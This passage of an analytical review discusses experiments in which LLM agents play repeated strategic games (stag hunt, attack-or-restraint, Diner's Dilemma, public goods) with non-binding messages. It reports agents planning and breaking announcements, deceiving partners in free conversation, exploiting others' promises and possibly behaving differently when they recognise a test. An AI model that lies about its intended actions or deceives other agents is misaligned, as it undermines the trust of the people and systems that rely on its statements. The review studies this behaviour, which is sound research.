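The 52.2% for the paired groups may mean that models from one family share habits that help them coordinate. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest similar training as the cause. But a group of two pairs contains only two families, and if it leaves out the most cautious model, it will do better for that reason alone.

### Attack or restraint

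The experiment in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) comes closest to a choice with safety at stake. In each period, two agents chose between attacking and doing nothing. The game ended at the first attack or after ten periods, but Chupilkin told the agents only that the number of periods was unknown. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

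Chupilkin ranked the outcomes instead of giving them numbers. For each agent, the best outcome was to attack while the other did nothing. Both doing nothing came second, and both attacking came third. The worst was to do nothing and be attacked.

This ranking makes a single period a prisoner's dilemma, in which talk should achieve nothing. Repetition can change that if an agent collects the payoff for restraint in every peaceful period. Suppose the four outcomes have payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the game continues with probability one half after each peaceful period. Lasting peace is then worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ... = 6. Attacking a peaceful partner yields only 5, so an agent does better to keep the peace if its partner will. The choice between lasting restraint and immediate attack is now a stag hunt, in which restraint is the better choice if the partner is more than 50% likely to show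 it too. The stag hunt is also of Aumann's kind, because an attacker gets 5 if its partner trusts it and 1 if its partner attacks as well.

The prompt did not specify whether payoffs add up over the periods, so the models could read the game either way. In its recorded reasoning, Claude Sonnet compared an "ongoing stream of second-best outcomes" with a single best one. In one game, GPT-5 attacked in the first period because attacking guaranteed it would avoid the worst outcome.

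Each model played 20 games without messages and 20 with public messages, apparently against itself. Attacks ended 52 of the 80 games without messages (65%) and 34 of the 80 with them (42.5%). These totals are sums of the counts for each model, calculated from the percentages that Chupilkin reports.

| Model | Games ending in an attack, no messages | Games ending in an attack, with messages |
|---|---|---|
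| GPT-5 | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Gemini | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 15 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Gemini and GPT-5 Mini account for nearly all of the change. Sonnet had no room to improve, and GPT-5 attacked almost regardless.

The models also wrote very different messages. GPT-5 Mini kept repeating a pledge to do nothing and asked the other agent to do the same. Sonnet wrote about partnership and trust in 37% of its messages, while Gemini appealed to shared long-term gains in 36%. GPT-5 proposed rules in 29% of its messages. In one game it promised never to attack without first declaring "ATTACK NEXT ROUND", so that neither side would need to fear a surprise. But 49% of GPT-5's messages argued openly for attacking. A few long games weigh heavily in these percentages, because a game that stays peaceful for ten periods can contain twenty messages,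 while one that ends at once contains two.

In one of Chupilkin's games between two GPT-5 agents, one proposed cooperation and the other wrote that attacking was the dominant choice and that it was "attacking now". The announcement was honest but probably gave no warning, because the agents wrote their messages together with their actions and could read each other's messages only in the next period.

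That delay makes it hard to attribute the fall in attacks to trust in messages. Of the 34 attacks in games with messages, 33 came in the first period, before either agent could have read a message. The improvement also arose in that period, which 47 games with messages got through peacefully, compared with 29 without. After that, peace broke down in one game in each condition, so it was about as durable without messages as with them.

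The agents that held back in the first period can't have been responding to a promise. They may have expected to be able to talk later, or known that the other agent would see what they wrote. Describing a communication channel to a model may also be enough to make it more cooperative. Chupilkin found more reasoning about trust and signalling when messages were public (14% of entries, compared with 5% without), which is compatible with all three explanations.

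Messages also left the number of one-sided attacks almost unchanged. One agent attacked while the other did nothing in 25 games without messages and 27 games with them. Mutual attacks fell from 27 to 7. In total, 79 of 160 agents attacked without messages and 41 of 160 with them, but about as many peaceful agents came under attack with messages as without.

In another version without messages, Chupilkin told the agents that there would be exactly ten periods. All 80 games then ended in an attack, including all of Sonnet's. Some agents reasoned that attacking is best in the last period, so there is nothing to protect in the period before, and so on back to the start. Chupilkin did not test messages under this condition. Agents that meet for a single job with a known deadline would be in a similar position.

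### Steadier play

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) describes by far the largest of the three experiments, with 19,200 pairings of ten rounds each. The agents ran on four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. Both agents in a pairing used the same model. They played a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma, chicken (which the paper calls snowdrift) or harmony, a game in which an agent scores higher by cooperating, whatever the other agent does. Each game had six settings, such as a friendship, a workplace team or relations between countries. Each combination of model, game and setting was run in 100 pairings with messages and 100 without.

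The main measure was switching, meaning how often an agent's action differed from its action in the previous round. It fell from 63.8% without messages to 18.9% with them. An agent that switches less is more predictable from round to round, but it isn't necessarily more cooperative. Its switching rate is zero whether it cooperates in all ten rounds or takes the fallback in all ten. Two agents that alternate together between cooperating and taking the fallback switch every time, yet they cooperate with each other in half the rounds.

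Lorè and colleagues therefore also counted how often both agents cooperated, and this rose in every game.

| Game | Both cooperate, no messages | Both cooperate, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 55.9% | 82.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 42.2% | 72.3% |
| Chicken | 48.3% | 75.3% |
| Harmony | 57.5% | 83.4% |

The effect of messages varied by model. In the stag hunt, Qwen's rate of cooperation rose from 48% to 92% with messages, and Granite's rose from 57% to 86%. Gemma and Falcon already cooperated about nine times in ten without messages, and messages made no clear difference.

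Distrust probably doesn't explain the poor start of Qwen and Granite. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen's agents and 83.2% of Granite's changed their action after every round, even in the harmony game, where an agent should cooperate no matter how little it trusts its partner. Random choice wouldn't produce this pattern either, because an agent that picks independently each round switches at most half the time on average. Lorè and colleagues say the behaviour is consistent with a tendency to avoid repeating the last answer, but they didn't test this. For these two models, messages seem mainly to have stopped agents from switching automatically.

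Lorè and colleagues compared play with and without messages in 96 combinations of model, game and setting. Messages clearly reduced switching in 71 combinations, increased it in five and made no clear difference in 20. Four of the five increases were in the friendship setting, where Falcon switched more in chicken and harmony, and Gemma switched more in the stag hunt and harmony. The fifth was Gemma in the stag hunt in the team setting. The cause is unknown. The team setting, in which two colleagues share a project while each tries to earn a promotion, most resembles the shared workspaces where agents now meet.

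Each agent could send one short sentence per round, which its partner read before acting. The instructions forbade agents to disclose their actions or strategy and told them to evaluate the messages they received critically. The experiment can therefore show that general talk helps, but it doesn't test whether agents keep a stated promise.

Lorè and colleagues tested the effect of the message text by changing only the latest message in recorded decisions and recalculating each model's probabilities. In Qwen, the partner's real message lowered expected switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message, while four irrelevant sentences, beginning with a statement that the sky is blue, lowered it by 7.4 points. In Falcon, the irrelevant sentences reduced switching about as much as the real message. In Granite and Gemma, the latest real message did not reduce switching, so Granite's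 large improvement over ten rounds must have come from something else, such as earlier messages or the agent's own messages.

A second test gives better evidence that the models took account of what a message meant. After cooperating or defecting, the partner wrote either that it would seek the mutually beneficial outcome or that it would put its own score first. Compared with the cooperative message, the selfish one raised Gemma's expected switching by about 12 points when the partner had just cooperated and lowered it by about 24 points when the partner had just defected. All four models' reactions to the wording depended on the partner's last action, though not all in the same way. Expected switching doesn't show whether an agent believed the message.

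Lorè and colleagues also searched the internal activity of Qwen and Falcon for a component that distinguishes cooperative from selfish messages. When they removed it from one late layer of Qwen during a prisoner's dilemma, switching rose from 6% to 70%, so steady play depends on that component in some way. But they didn't remove a random component for comparison, so the disruption may not be specific to the meaning of the messages.

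### Games in which messages backfired

Cobben and colleagues also tested non-binding messages on six of their models. Without help, these models reached the best joint outcome 62% of the time. The researchers added text to each scenario so that a model would reason as if the players had exchanged messages. This helped on average, but in chicken the share of games in which both players insisted and crashed rose from 6% to 26%. When the text indicated that the other side would swerve, models often went straight. That is the best reply to a player that yields, but if both players reason this way, they crash. Announcing the safe action can thus cause the harm it is meant to prevent, even when each agent believes the announcement.

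Messages can also hinder cooperation in other games. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, and assigned each agent a cooperative or selfish personality. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages generally made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative in all three languages. They made Llama more cooperative in Arabic and in most of the English games, but less so in Vietnamese. Over ten rounds of the battle of the sexes, GPT-4o agents learned to match each other's choices better without messages than with them. The results for that game are unstable and come from fewer trials.

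Madmoun and Lahlou found a different kind of harm in a public goods game. In each round, four agents received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, and agents could then pay to punish one another. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut average earnings from 184 to 128 tokens. According to Madmoun and Lahlou, agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. In experiments with mixed groups, agents have also exploited what others announced.

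When Madmoun and Lahlou multiplied the pot by 4 instead of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100%, and earnings rose as well. Cooperation is easier in this version because each of the four players gets back the whole of every token it contributes, and so loses nothing, whereas with a multiplier of 1.6 it gets back only 0.4 tokens. They used this easier version to check their results on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, where cooperation rose from 0% to 100%. They did not run the stag hunt on those models.

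### Trust, prompts and familiar games

An agent can act on another's announcement only if the sender can state its action and the message arrives in time. The three experiments in which messages helped differ in both respects.

| Experiment | Who played | Could agents state their action? | Did they read messages before their first choice? | Did the prompt name the game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madmoun and Lahlou | Four different models, or two same-family pairs | Yes, in one word | Yes | Yes |
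| Chupilkin | Apparently copies of one model | Yes | No | No |
| Lorè and colleagues | Copies of one model | No | Yes | No |

Only the pilot tested announcements that agents could read before acting, and only the pilot mixed models from different developers. Its models could also most easily have relied on what they had learned about the game in training, because the prompt called it a stag hunt. The prompt used that name both with and without messages, so recognizing the game can't by itself explain the difference between 0% and 96.7%. But textbooks and papers present the stag hunt as a problem of trust that communication can solve. The word "stag" may therefore lead a model trained on them to follow the standard solution, and the same model might be slower to cooperate in a software dispute with the same payoffs.

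Models may recognize a game even when it isn't named. Chupilkin never named the game, but when the agents were told the number of periods, Gemini announced that it would use "backward induction" and worked through the argument. Buscemi and colleagues suspect that models were so cooperative by default in earlier experiments because of their knowledge of classic games, which is partly why they assigned personalities to the models.

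Familiarity can also reduce cooperation. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from their prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, models defected about 91% of the time. Adding the payoffs to the stories lowered the rate at which models reached the best joint outcome in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by 10.6 points on average. The effect was concentrated in some models, including the GPT-5 family, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o hardly changed. In all three experiments with messages, the agents knew the payoffs or their ranking, so they may have cooperated unusually little to begin with and had more room to improve.

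Another possibility is that models behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. Cobben and colleagues used a separate model to look for signs of this in the reasoning of ten of the models they tested. It found them in 0.34% of cases, but it could detect only what the models wrote down.

The order of the options also matters. Lorè and colleagues always called the cooperative action A and listed it first. In the pure coordination games of Cobben and colleagues, models matched each other 10.5 points less often when the options appeared in random order, which shows that some models had been choosing the first option. A preference for the first option could partly explain why Qwen and Granite settled on cooperation rather than the fallback once messages had made their choices steady, but it can't explain why they alternated without messages.

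## Announcements among models from three developers

In Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, models from four developers coordinated by exchanging a single word, but none of them could gain by lying. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mixed models from three developers in games where agents can often gain by breaking their announcements. The experiment is the most direct test so far of whether agents from rival developers keep their announcements and interpret each other's in the same way. Agents in single-model groups broke about half of their announcements. In mixed groups, Llama lost heavily to the other two models in one game, though the reason is less certain than the paper suggests.

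The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick, called GPT, Claude and Llama below.

### Plan, announce, act

Five agents play the same game for ten rounds. At the start of each round, every agent is prompted to write a private plan covering which action it intends to take, what it will say in public and how it will react to the others. The agents then announce their intended actions in a fixed order, and each can read the announcements made before its own. After the last announcement, every agent sees all the announcements next to its own plan and privately chooses its real action, which can differ from the one it announced.

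The agents then see all the actions and payoffs. Each one scores its trust in every other agent from 1 ("will definitely defect/lie") to 5 ("reliably follows through") and explains the score in a sentence or two. Each agent's notes go into the prompt for its next private plan.

An agent breaks its announcement if it announces one action and takes another. Shi and colleagues count the break as planned if the agent's private plan already differed from the announcement. For example, an agent may plan to order an expensive dish, announce a cheap one and then order the expensive one. The break is unplanned if the agent plans and announces the cheap dish but switches to the expensive one after reading what the others say. The private plan is also text that the model generates, and Shi and colleagues warn that it may not reflect how the model arrives at its choice.

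The experiment had 126 conditions. In 18 of them, all five agents ran on the same model (three models in six games). The other 108 used mixed groups, with six pairings of a minority model and a majority model, each tested in six games and three speaking orders. Either one minority agent announced first, one announced last, or two announced second and fourth. Each condition ran 20 times, for a total of about 126,000 individual decisions.

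### How often the models broke their announcements

The table shows the share of announcements that agents in single-model groups broke. The figure in brackets is the share of those breaks that were planned, calculated from the paper's breakdown of each condition.

| Game | What makes it difficult | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | The diners split the bill equally, whatever each one orders | 96.7% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (100%) |
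| El Farol Bar | Going out pays only if at most two of the five go | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | The lake collapses if the five catch more than 15 fish in total | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | One agent must give up a small gain, or all suffer a large loss | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| Public Goods | A contributor gets back only 0.3 of each token it puts in | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
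| Weakest Link | The lowest effort in the group sets everyone's reward | 15.3% (76%) | 0% | 25.0% (75%) |

Overall, about four in five broken announcements were planned. No model was honest or dishonest in every game. Claude kept all 1,000 of its announcements in Weakest Link but broke most of those it made in the Volunteer's Dilemma, while Llama was by far the most reliable model in the Tragedy of the Commons and the least reliable in Public Goods. A developer that measured its agent's honesty in one game would learn little about how it behaves in another.

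GPT's unplanned breaks in the Volunteer's Dilemma plausibly result from the game's payoffs. An agent that volunteers gets 0, the rest get 1 each if anyone volunteers, and everyone loses 5 if nobody does. An agent that has offered to volunteer and then reads another agent's offer can gain 1 by withdrawing its own, as long as the other agent doesn't do the same.

The first round of the Claude and Llama groups shows the danger. The average payoff was exactly −5, which is possible only if nobody volunteered in any of either model's 20 groups. Since 60% of the Claude agents and 98% of the Llama agents broke their announcements in that round, they must have promised to volunteer. If an agent believed even one other agent's promise, its best choice was to break its own.

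Breaking an announcement can also benefit the group. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left all five better off. GPT agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. The two models broke their announcements almost equally often, but Llama groups earned an average of 2.99 per round and GPT groups 2.00.

### One round of the Diner's Dilemma

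The expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner who eats it and adds 8 to the bill. The cheap dish is worth 5 and adds 2. Each diner's payoff is the value of its own dish minus one fifth of the bill.

| Orders | Each diner with the expensive dish | Each diner with the cheap dish |
|---|---|---|
| Five cheap | – | 3.00 |
| Four cheap, one expensive | 6.80 | 1.80 |
| One cheap, four expensive | 3.20 | −1.80 |
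| Five expensive | 2.00 | – |

(In the third row, the paper's own table has the two payoffs the wrong way round. Its formula gives the figures above.)

Suppose all five agents announce the cheap dish, and then four order the expensive one while the fifth keeps its word. The bill is 4 × 8 + 2 = 34, so each owes 6.80. The honest agent gets 5 − 6.80 = −1.80 and the others get 10 − 6.80 = 3.20. If the honest agent had ordered the expensive dish as well, the bill would have been 40 and everyone would have received 2.

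Switching from the cheap dish to the expensive one adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and 6 to the bill, of which the diner pays 1.20. The diner therefore gains 3.80 whatever the others order, and each of the others pays 1.20 more. A single round is thus a five-player prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise to order the cheap dish is not credible.

### One Llama agent among four others

When one Llama agent joined four GPT agents and announced first, it earned 0.82 per round on average and the GPT agents earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Llama earned even less when it announced last, after reading what everyone else had said, averaging 0.23 with GPT and −0.10 with Claude.

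Average payoffs in this game depend only on how often each side orders each dish, so those rates can be calculated from the payoffs. When Llama announced first, the GPT and Claude agents must have ordered the expensive dish almost every time. Llama must have ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds with GPT and about 52% with Claude, whereas in all-Llama groups it almost always ordered the cheap dish. Llama therefore adapted to its partners, but not enough to avoid the loss.

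The advantage was larger for a lone GPT or Claude agent among four Llama agents. A Claude agent that announced first earned 5.99, compared with 1.95 for the Llama agents. A GPT agent that announced last ordered the expensive dish every time and earned 6.31, compared with 1.82 for the Llama agents. But a GPT agent that announced first earned only 4.15, which means that it ordered the cheap dish in about two thirds of rounds, even though ordering the expensive dish always earns an agent more in this game.

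The results for groups with two minority agents are harder to use. Two Llama agents among three GPT agents earned 4.38, which was 2.85 more than their partners, whereas a single Llama agent earned less than its partners. The difference could be a real effect of adding a second Llama agent, but some labels may also have been swapped. In El Farol, two Llama agents among three Claude agents reportedly earned 6.95, although Llama agents earned almost nothing in all-Llama groups. The figures for two Claude agents among three Llama agents are almost the same, with the Claude agents earning 7.00.

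### Honest announcements of a poor outcome

Claude and GPT did not exploit each other in the Diner's Dilemma. In groups with four agents of one model and one of the other, nearly everyone ordered the expensive dish in every round and earned 2. According to Shi and colleagues, about 90% of agents announced the cheap dish in the first round but ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, all of them truthfully announced the expensive dish, and their trust scores had risen from about 1.3 to about 4.

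The detailed results support this account for one GPT agent among four Claude agents, but not for one Claude agent among four GPT agents. In the second case, the GPT agents broke 66% to 76% of their announcements over the ten rounds. If all of them had been honest from the fourth round on, they could have broken at most 30%. In groups of only GPT agents, the agents never became honest and kept announcing the cheap dish for ten rounds to partners that gave them trust scores just above 1. Playing with several Claude agents seems to have made GPT more truthful.

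Honesty did not improve anyone's payoff, because the trust score measures only whether an agent does what it announces. An agent that always announces the expensive dish and then orders it deserves a trust score of 5. Its partners can predict its order perfectly, but their best reply is still the expensive dish, which gives them a payoff of 2 instead of −1.80.

As in Chupilkin's game, repetition could have made cooperation worthwhile. If one expensive order leads all five agents to order the expensive dish from then on, cheating earns 6.80 once and 2 in every later round, compared with a steady 3. If the game continues with probability d after each round, cheating earns no more on average than cooperating when 3/(1 − d) ≥ 6.80 + 2d/(1 − d), so d must be at least about 0.79. But the published prompts contain no statement that another round will follow, and agents that knew they would meet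 ten times might have acted differently. The prompt for the final choice also leaves out the trust scores and past payoffs, so these can affect the choice only through the plan.

In Public Goods, Claude agents became both more honest and more cooperative. They broke every announcement in the first round and 8% in the last, while their average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, which corresponds to each agent contributing about two of its five tokens instead of none. GPT agents became just as honest, but their payoff ended at about 5, so by the end they were truthfully announcing that they would contribute almost nothing.

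### When the agents' interests align

Weakest Link is the closest of the six games to a stag hunt. Each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own. If all choose 5, each gets 5. An agent that chooses 0 gets 0 whatever the others do, so zero effort is the fallback action. An agent that chooses 5 while another chooses 0 gets −10. If 0 and 5 were the only choices, choosing 5 would have the higher expected payoff only if the chance that all four others also chose 5 exceeded two thirds, or about 90% for each of them independently.

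The gaps between models were small here, at most 0.38. Every agent receives the same reward, based on the group's lowest effort, so one can do better than another only by working less. An agent that cuts its effort below the group's lowest also reduces its own payoff.

Small gaps do not mean that mixed groups did well, though. The average payoffs of groups of Claude and GPT agents varied greatly.

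| Group | Average payoff per agent |
|---|---|
| Five Claude | 5.0 |
| Four Claude, one GPT | 3.8 if GPT announced first, 4.8 if it announced last |
| Three of one, two of the other | 0.6 in one version, 2.0 in the other |
| Four GPT, one Claude | 1.5 if Claude announced first, 0.8 if it announced last |
| Five GPT | 0.6 |

Groups made up only of Claude agents reached the best outcome in every round, but Claude agents lost most of that outcome's value in groups with several GPT agents. The GPT agents lost just as much, so comparing the two models' payoffs would not reveal the loss. For agents that need to reach a safe joint outcome, this loss matters more than which model earns more.

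In the fourth round, agents in the GPT-only groups broke just 1% of their announcements but still earned only 0.64, so lying was not the main cause of GPT's poor result. Like many of the Manchester students in Clark's third game, the agents could believe each other's announcements and still end up at a poor equilibrium.

The paper also describes the payoff gaps in El Farol as small, but some of them are among the largest in the experiment. A Claude agent that announced last earned 8.51 more than its four Llama partners. Llama agents in this game usually announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed at home, where they earned 0. The Claude agent took a place they had left empty. This did not lower their payoffs, so a payoff gap is not always a sign of exploitation.

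### Do the models read announcements differently?

Shi and colleagues attribute Llama's losses in the Diner's Dilemma to differences in how the models treat announcements. In their view, Llama behaves as if the other players' announcements were binding, so it orders the cheap dish when they say they will, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as nonbinding and order the expensive dish regardless.

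An agent won't order the cheap dish just because it believes its partners will. If it is certain they will, it earns 6.80 by ordering the expensive dish and 3 by ordering the cheap one. It must also want to reciprocate, or have some other reason not to maximise its own payoff. The models may therefore understand the announcements in the same way but respond to them differently.

Some of the results with GPT do support the paper's interpretation. When a Llama agent announced first, its GPT partners announced the cheap dish in about 79% of cases, and Llama's orders matched their announcements in 52%. Because Llama ordered the cheap dish in only 31% of rounds, nearly all of those orders must have coincided with GPT announcements of the cheap dish. Yet Llama gave the GPT agents average trust scores of only 1.2 to 1.8, close to the bottom of the scale, and an agent that took their announcements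 as binding should have scored them higher.

Llama's larger loss, to Claude, fits this explanation less well. The Claude agents announced the cheap dish only about 14% of the time, and Llama ordered it in about half the rounds. By the same arithmetic, roughly four fifths of those cheap orders came in rounds with a truthful announcement of the expensive dish. If Llama had followed the announcements, it would have ordered the expensive dish far more often and lost much less.

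In all-Llama groups, the agents announced the expensive dish and gave each other trust scores of about 1.1, but still ordered the cheap dish. This behaviour is also hard to reconcile with a belief that announcements are binding.

Differences in ability could also explain the results. The prompt tells agents to maximise their payout, and an agent may order the cheap dish only because it failed to work out that the expensive one always pays more. Llama-4-Maverick is older than the other two models, and generating text with it cost about a twentieth as much as with GPT-5.2. Because the experiment used only one model from each developer, it can't separate the effect of the developer from that of the model's age or ability.

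Shi and colleagues propose testing their interpretation in future work by telling every agent explicitly what an announcement means and seeing whether the gaps disappear.

### Promises that the experimenters assigned

Another possibility is that Llama tends to order the cheap dish whatever anyone announces. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of single-round games, offers some evidence for this. It used the same six games, but the researchers wrote the announcements themselves. They told a model what it and the others had announced, then asked for its real action. They went through every possible combination of announcements, so every model faced the same situations. They asked each question five times and took the most common answer.

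This produced 24 situations in the Diner's Dilemma, with groups of three to five. The model had supposedly announced the cheap dish in half of them and the expensive dish in the other half. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Model | Broke a promise to order the cheap dish | Broke an announcement of the expensive dish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
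| Llama-3.3-70B | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

GPT-5 ordered the expensive dish every time. Llama ordered the cheap one in 21 of 24 situations, including all those in which it had supposedly announced the expensive one. Neither model's choice depended much on what anyone had announced, so the two models seem to prefer different dishes. The repeated games used newer versions of these models. If Llama-4-Maverick has a similar preference, that would explain why its agents ordered the cheap dish among themselves and often did so among Claude agents too, but not why Llama followed GPT's announcements so closely.

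Across all games and nine models, agents broke 56.6% of the assigned announcements. Most models broke between 54% and 68%. The exception was the smaller of two Qwen3 models from Alibaba, which broke 29.4%; the larger broke 56.6%. Two models from one developer can differ more from each other than most models from rival developers do.

These figures overstate how often the models deceived anyone. In Weakest Link, GPT-5 broke 83% of its announcements, or five in six. An agent that always matches the lowest effort the others have announced would be expected to break its announcements at the same rate, because its own assigned effort, chosen from six levels, would equal that lowest effort one time in six. Breaking an announcement in this way saves wasted effort or raises the group's reward. It also shows GPT-5 relying on others' announcements when they are useful, so a model can treat its own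 announcements as non-binding without ignoring everyone else's.

Shi and colleagues sorted the broken announcements by who benefited. Models broke their announcements 72.9% of the time when they could raise their own payoff without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would come at the group's expense. The models were more willing to break an announcement when doing so didn't harm the group, although some of the difference comes from the games themselves.

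The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether models know they are breaking promises. GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning behind 20,428 breaks in the single-round games, and for most models, most of the breaks showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. In the repeated games, most breaks were planned. But only in the repeated games were agents asked to write down, in answer to separate questions, what they would do and what they would say. An agent may also be less likely to treat an announcement as a promise if it never made the announcement itself. It is unclear how much of the planning comes from the models and how much from the questions.

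### Later models and freer conversation

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues studied this problem with a later model, GPT-5.4. They placed agents in a simulation in which they gather resources, gave them goals through a story and let them talk freely. No prompt mentioned deception or strategy. Agents with fully aligned goals were deceptive in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for agents with competing goals and 19.31% for agents with a mixture of the two. Agents therefore deceive each other even without a protocol that separates the plan from the announcement. The percentages count messages, so they can't be compared directly with rates of broken announcements. Because every agent ran on GPT-5.4, the study can't show whether later models from different developers understand each other better.

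Broken promises were much rarer in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), which tested Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Qwen in a game where agents decide how much of 20 tokens to contribute. Qwen contributed nothing when it played without communication and was the least reliable model once agents could talk, but it still broke only 13.3% of its 143 explicit promises. Every other model's rate was about a tenth of that. The rules may explain some of the difference from the repeated games, in which Shi and colleagues required every agent to name an action in every round, even if it had reason to hide its intentions. When promises are optional, an agent that intends to defect can avoid breaking a promise by not making one.

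## One liar, or messages that only some can see

In Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, no agent was told to lie, and every agent saw every message. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) changed these two conditions one at a time. In some games, one agent announced that it would hunt the stag and then hunted the hare. In others, each agent could read only some of the announcements.

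The payoffs were the same as before (10 for a joint stag hunt, 3 for the hare and 0 for a failed hunt), and each trial lasted five rounds. In each round, the agents each broadcast one word at the same time and then chose. The main group consisted of the four models from the earlier pilot: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. In a second group, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Llama and DeepSeek, and in a third, GPT-4o replaced Llama alone. Each group played 20 trials in each of twelve conditions, for 720 trials in total. The figures below are for the main group unless otherwise noted.

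The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so trials that start from the same prompt can be almost identical. Twenty such trials are weaker evidence than twenty independent games, so the published margins of error are probably too narrow.

### How much trust four players need

An agent should hunt the stag only if the chance that all three others will hunt it is above 0.3. How likely each of them must be to hunt it depends on how much the agent already knows.

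| What the agent knows about the other three | Chance of cooperating that each uncertain player must exceed |
|---|---|
| All three are uncertain | 0.67 |
| One is certain to cooperate, two are uncertain | 0.55 |
| Two are 90% likely to cooperate, one is uncertain | 0.37 |
| Two are certain to cooperate, one is uncertain | 0.30 |

The first figure is the cube root of 0.3 and the second is the square root. Both assume that the uncertain players choose independently and that each is as likely to cooperate as the others. But agents that read the same messages may well act alike. If the three always made the same choice, a 0.3 chance that they all cooperate would be enough.

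### An agent that always breaks its word

The liar was a short script that always sent the word "stag" and always hunted the hare. El Mir and colleagues call it Byzantine, after a classic computer science problem in which some of an army's generals may be traitors. With this player in the group, all four could never hunt the stag together, so joint cooperation necessarily fell from 77% of rounds to 0%. The table shows how often the other players hunted the stag, which is more informative.

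| Condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liar | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One liar | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two liars | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One player that always says "stag" but defects half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

Almost all of them believed the announcements in the first round, and fewer than half still hunted the stag in the second. The paper stresses that about 50% continued to cooperate after detecting the betrayal, but that average includes the first round, when there was nothing to detect. Over the last four rounds, the average was 38%.

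Cooperation also declined a little without a liar. If one agent hunts the hare for any reason, the other three get 0, and some of them then play more cautiously.

The liar earned 3 a round, when it could have earned 10 by keeping its word. The player that defected half the time averaged 2.64, which El Mir and colleagues describe as an 11% premium over the 2.37 that its partners earned. It would have done better by always hunting the hare, and players in groups without a liar averaged 8.0. The experiment is therefore relevant to faulty or malicious agents rather than selfish ones.

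Occasional betrayal still did a lot of damage. The unreliable player hunted the stag in roughly half the rounds, but all four players did so in only 12%. When the unreliable player kept its word, at least one of the others had already given up on the stag about three quarters of the time.

### Models that stop and models that persist

El Mir and colleagues call a model defection-prone if, in more than half of its trials, it hunted the hare in every round after the first betrayal, and cooperation-persistent otherwise. Mixtral switched to hare for good in all 13 of its trials and DeepSeek in all 19. Qwen did so in 2 of 15 and Llama in 3 of 13.

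The defection-prone models earned 2.42 a round and the persistent ones 0.45. Because nobody could earn 10, these payoffs depended only on how often each kind hunted the hare. An agent that hunts the stag once and then the hare four times averages 2.40, so the defection-prone models behaved almost exactly like that. The persistent models must have hunted the stag in about 85% of rounds.

Trying once more after a betrayal can be sensible. An agent that does so in the second round loses at most 3 in that round, and if it restores cooperation for the last four rounds, it gains 7 in each of them. An agent that will otherwise give up should therefore try again if it thinks the chance of success is above 3/31, or about 10%. The agents couldn't do this exact sum, because the published prompts give the number of the current round but not the total. It is much harder to defend trusting a player for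 four more rounds when that player has never kept its word. In one trial, Qwen noted in the fifth round that the same player had hunted the hare every time, but thought the cooperative words "might indicate a growing trust among the players" and hunted the stag again.

The paper says that agents noticed the betrayal within one round, but this may not be true of the persistent models. Across all the experiments, the researchers found the theme of detected betrayal in 88–92% of the reasoning of Mixtral and Claude Sonnet, but in only 16–21% for the persistent models. A fifth of the reasoning comes from first rounds, when no betrayal had happened yet, so the theme must also include worries about betrayal. Even so, Qwen and Llama seem to have given much less weight to other agents' actions than to their messages. Llama-3.3-70B had a similar tendency in the single-round Diner's Dilemma, where it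 mostly ordered the cheap dish whatever the others had announced.

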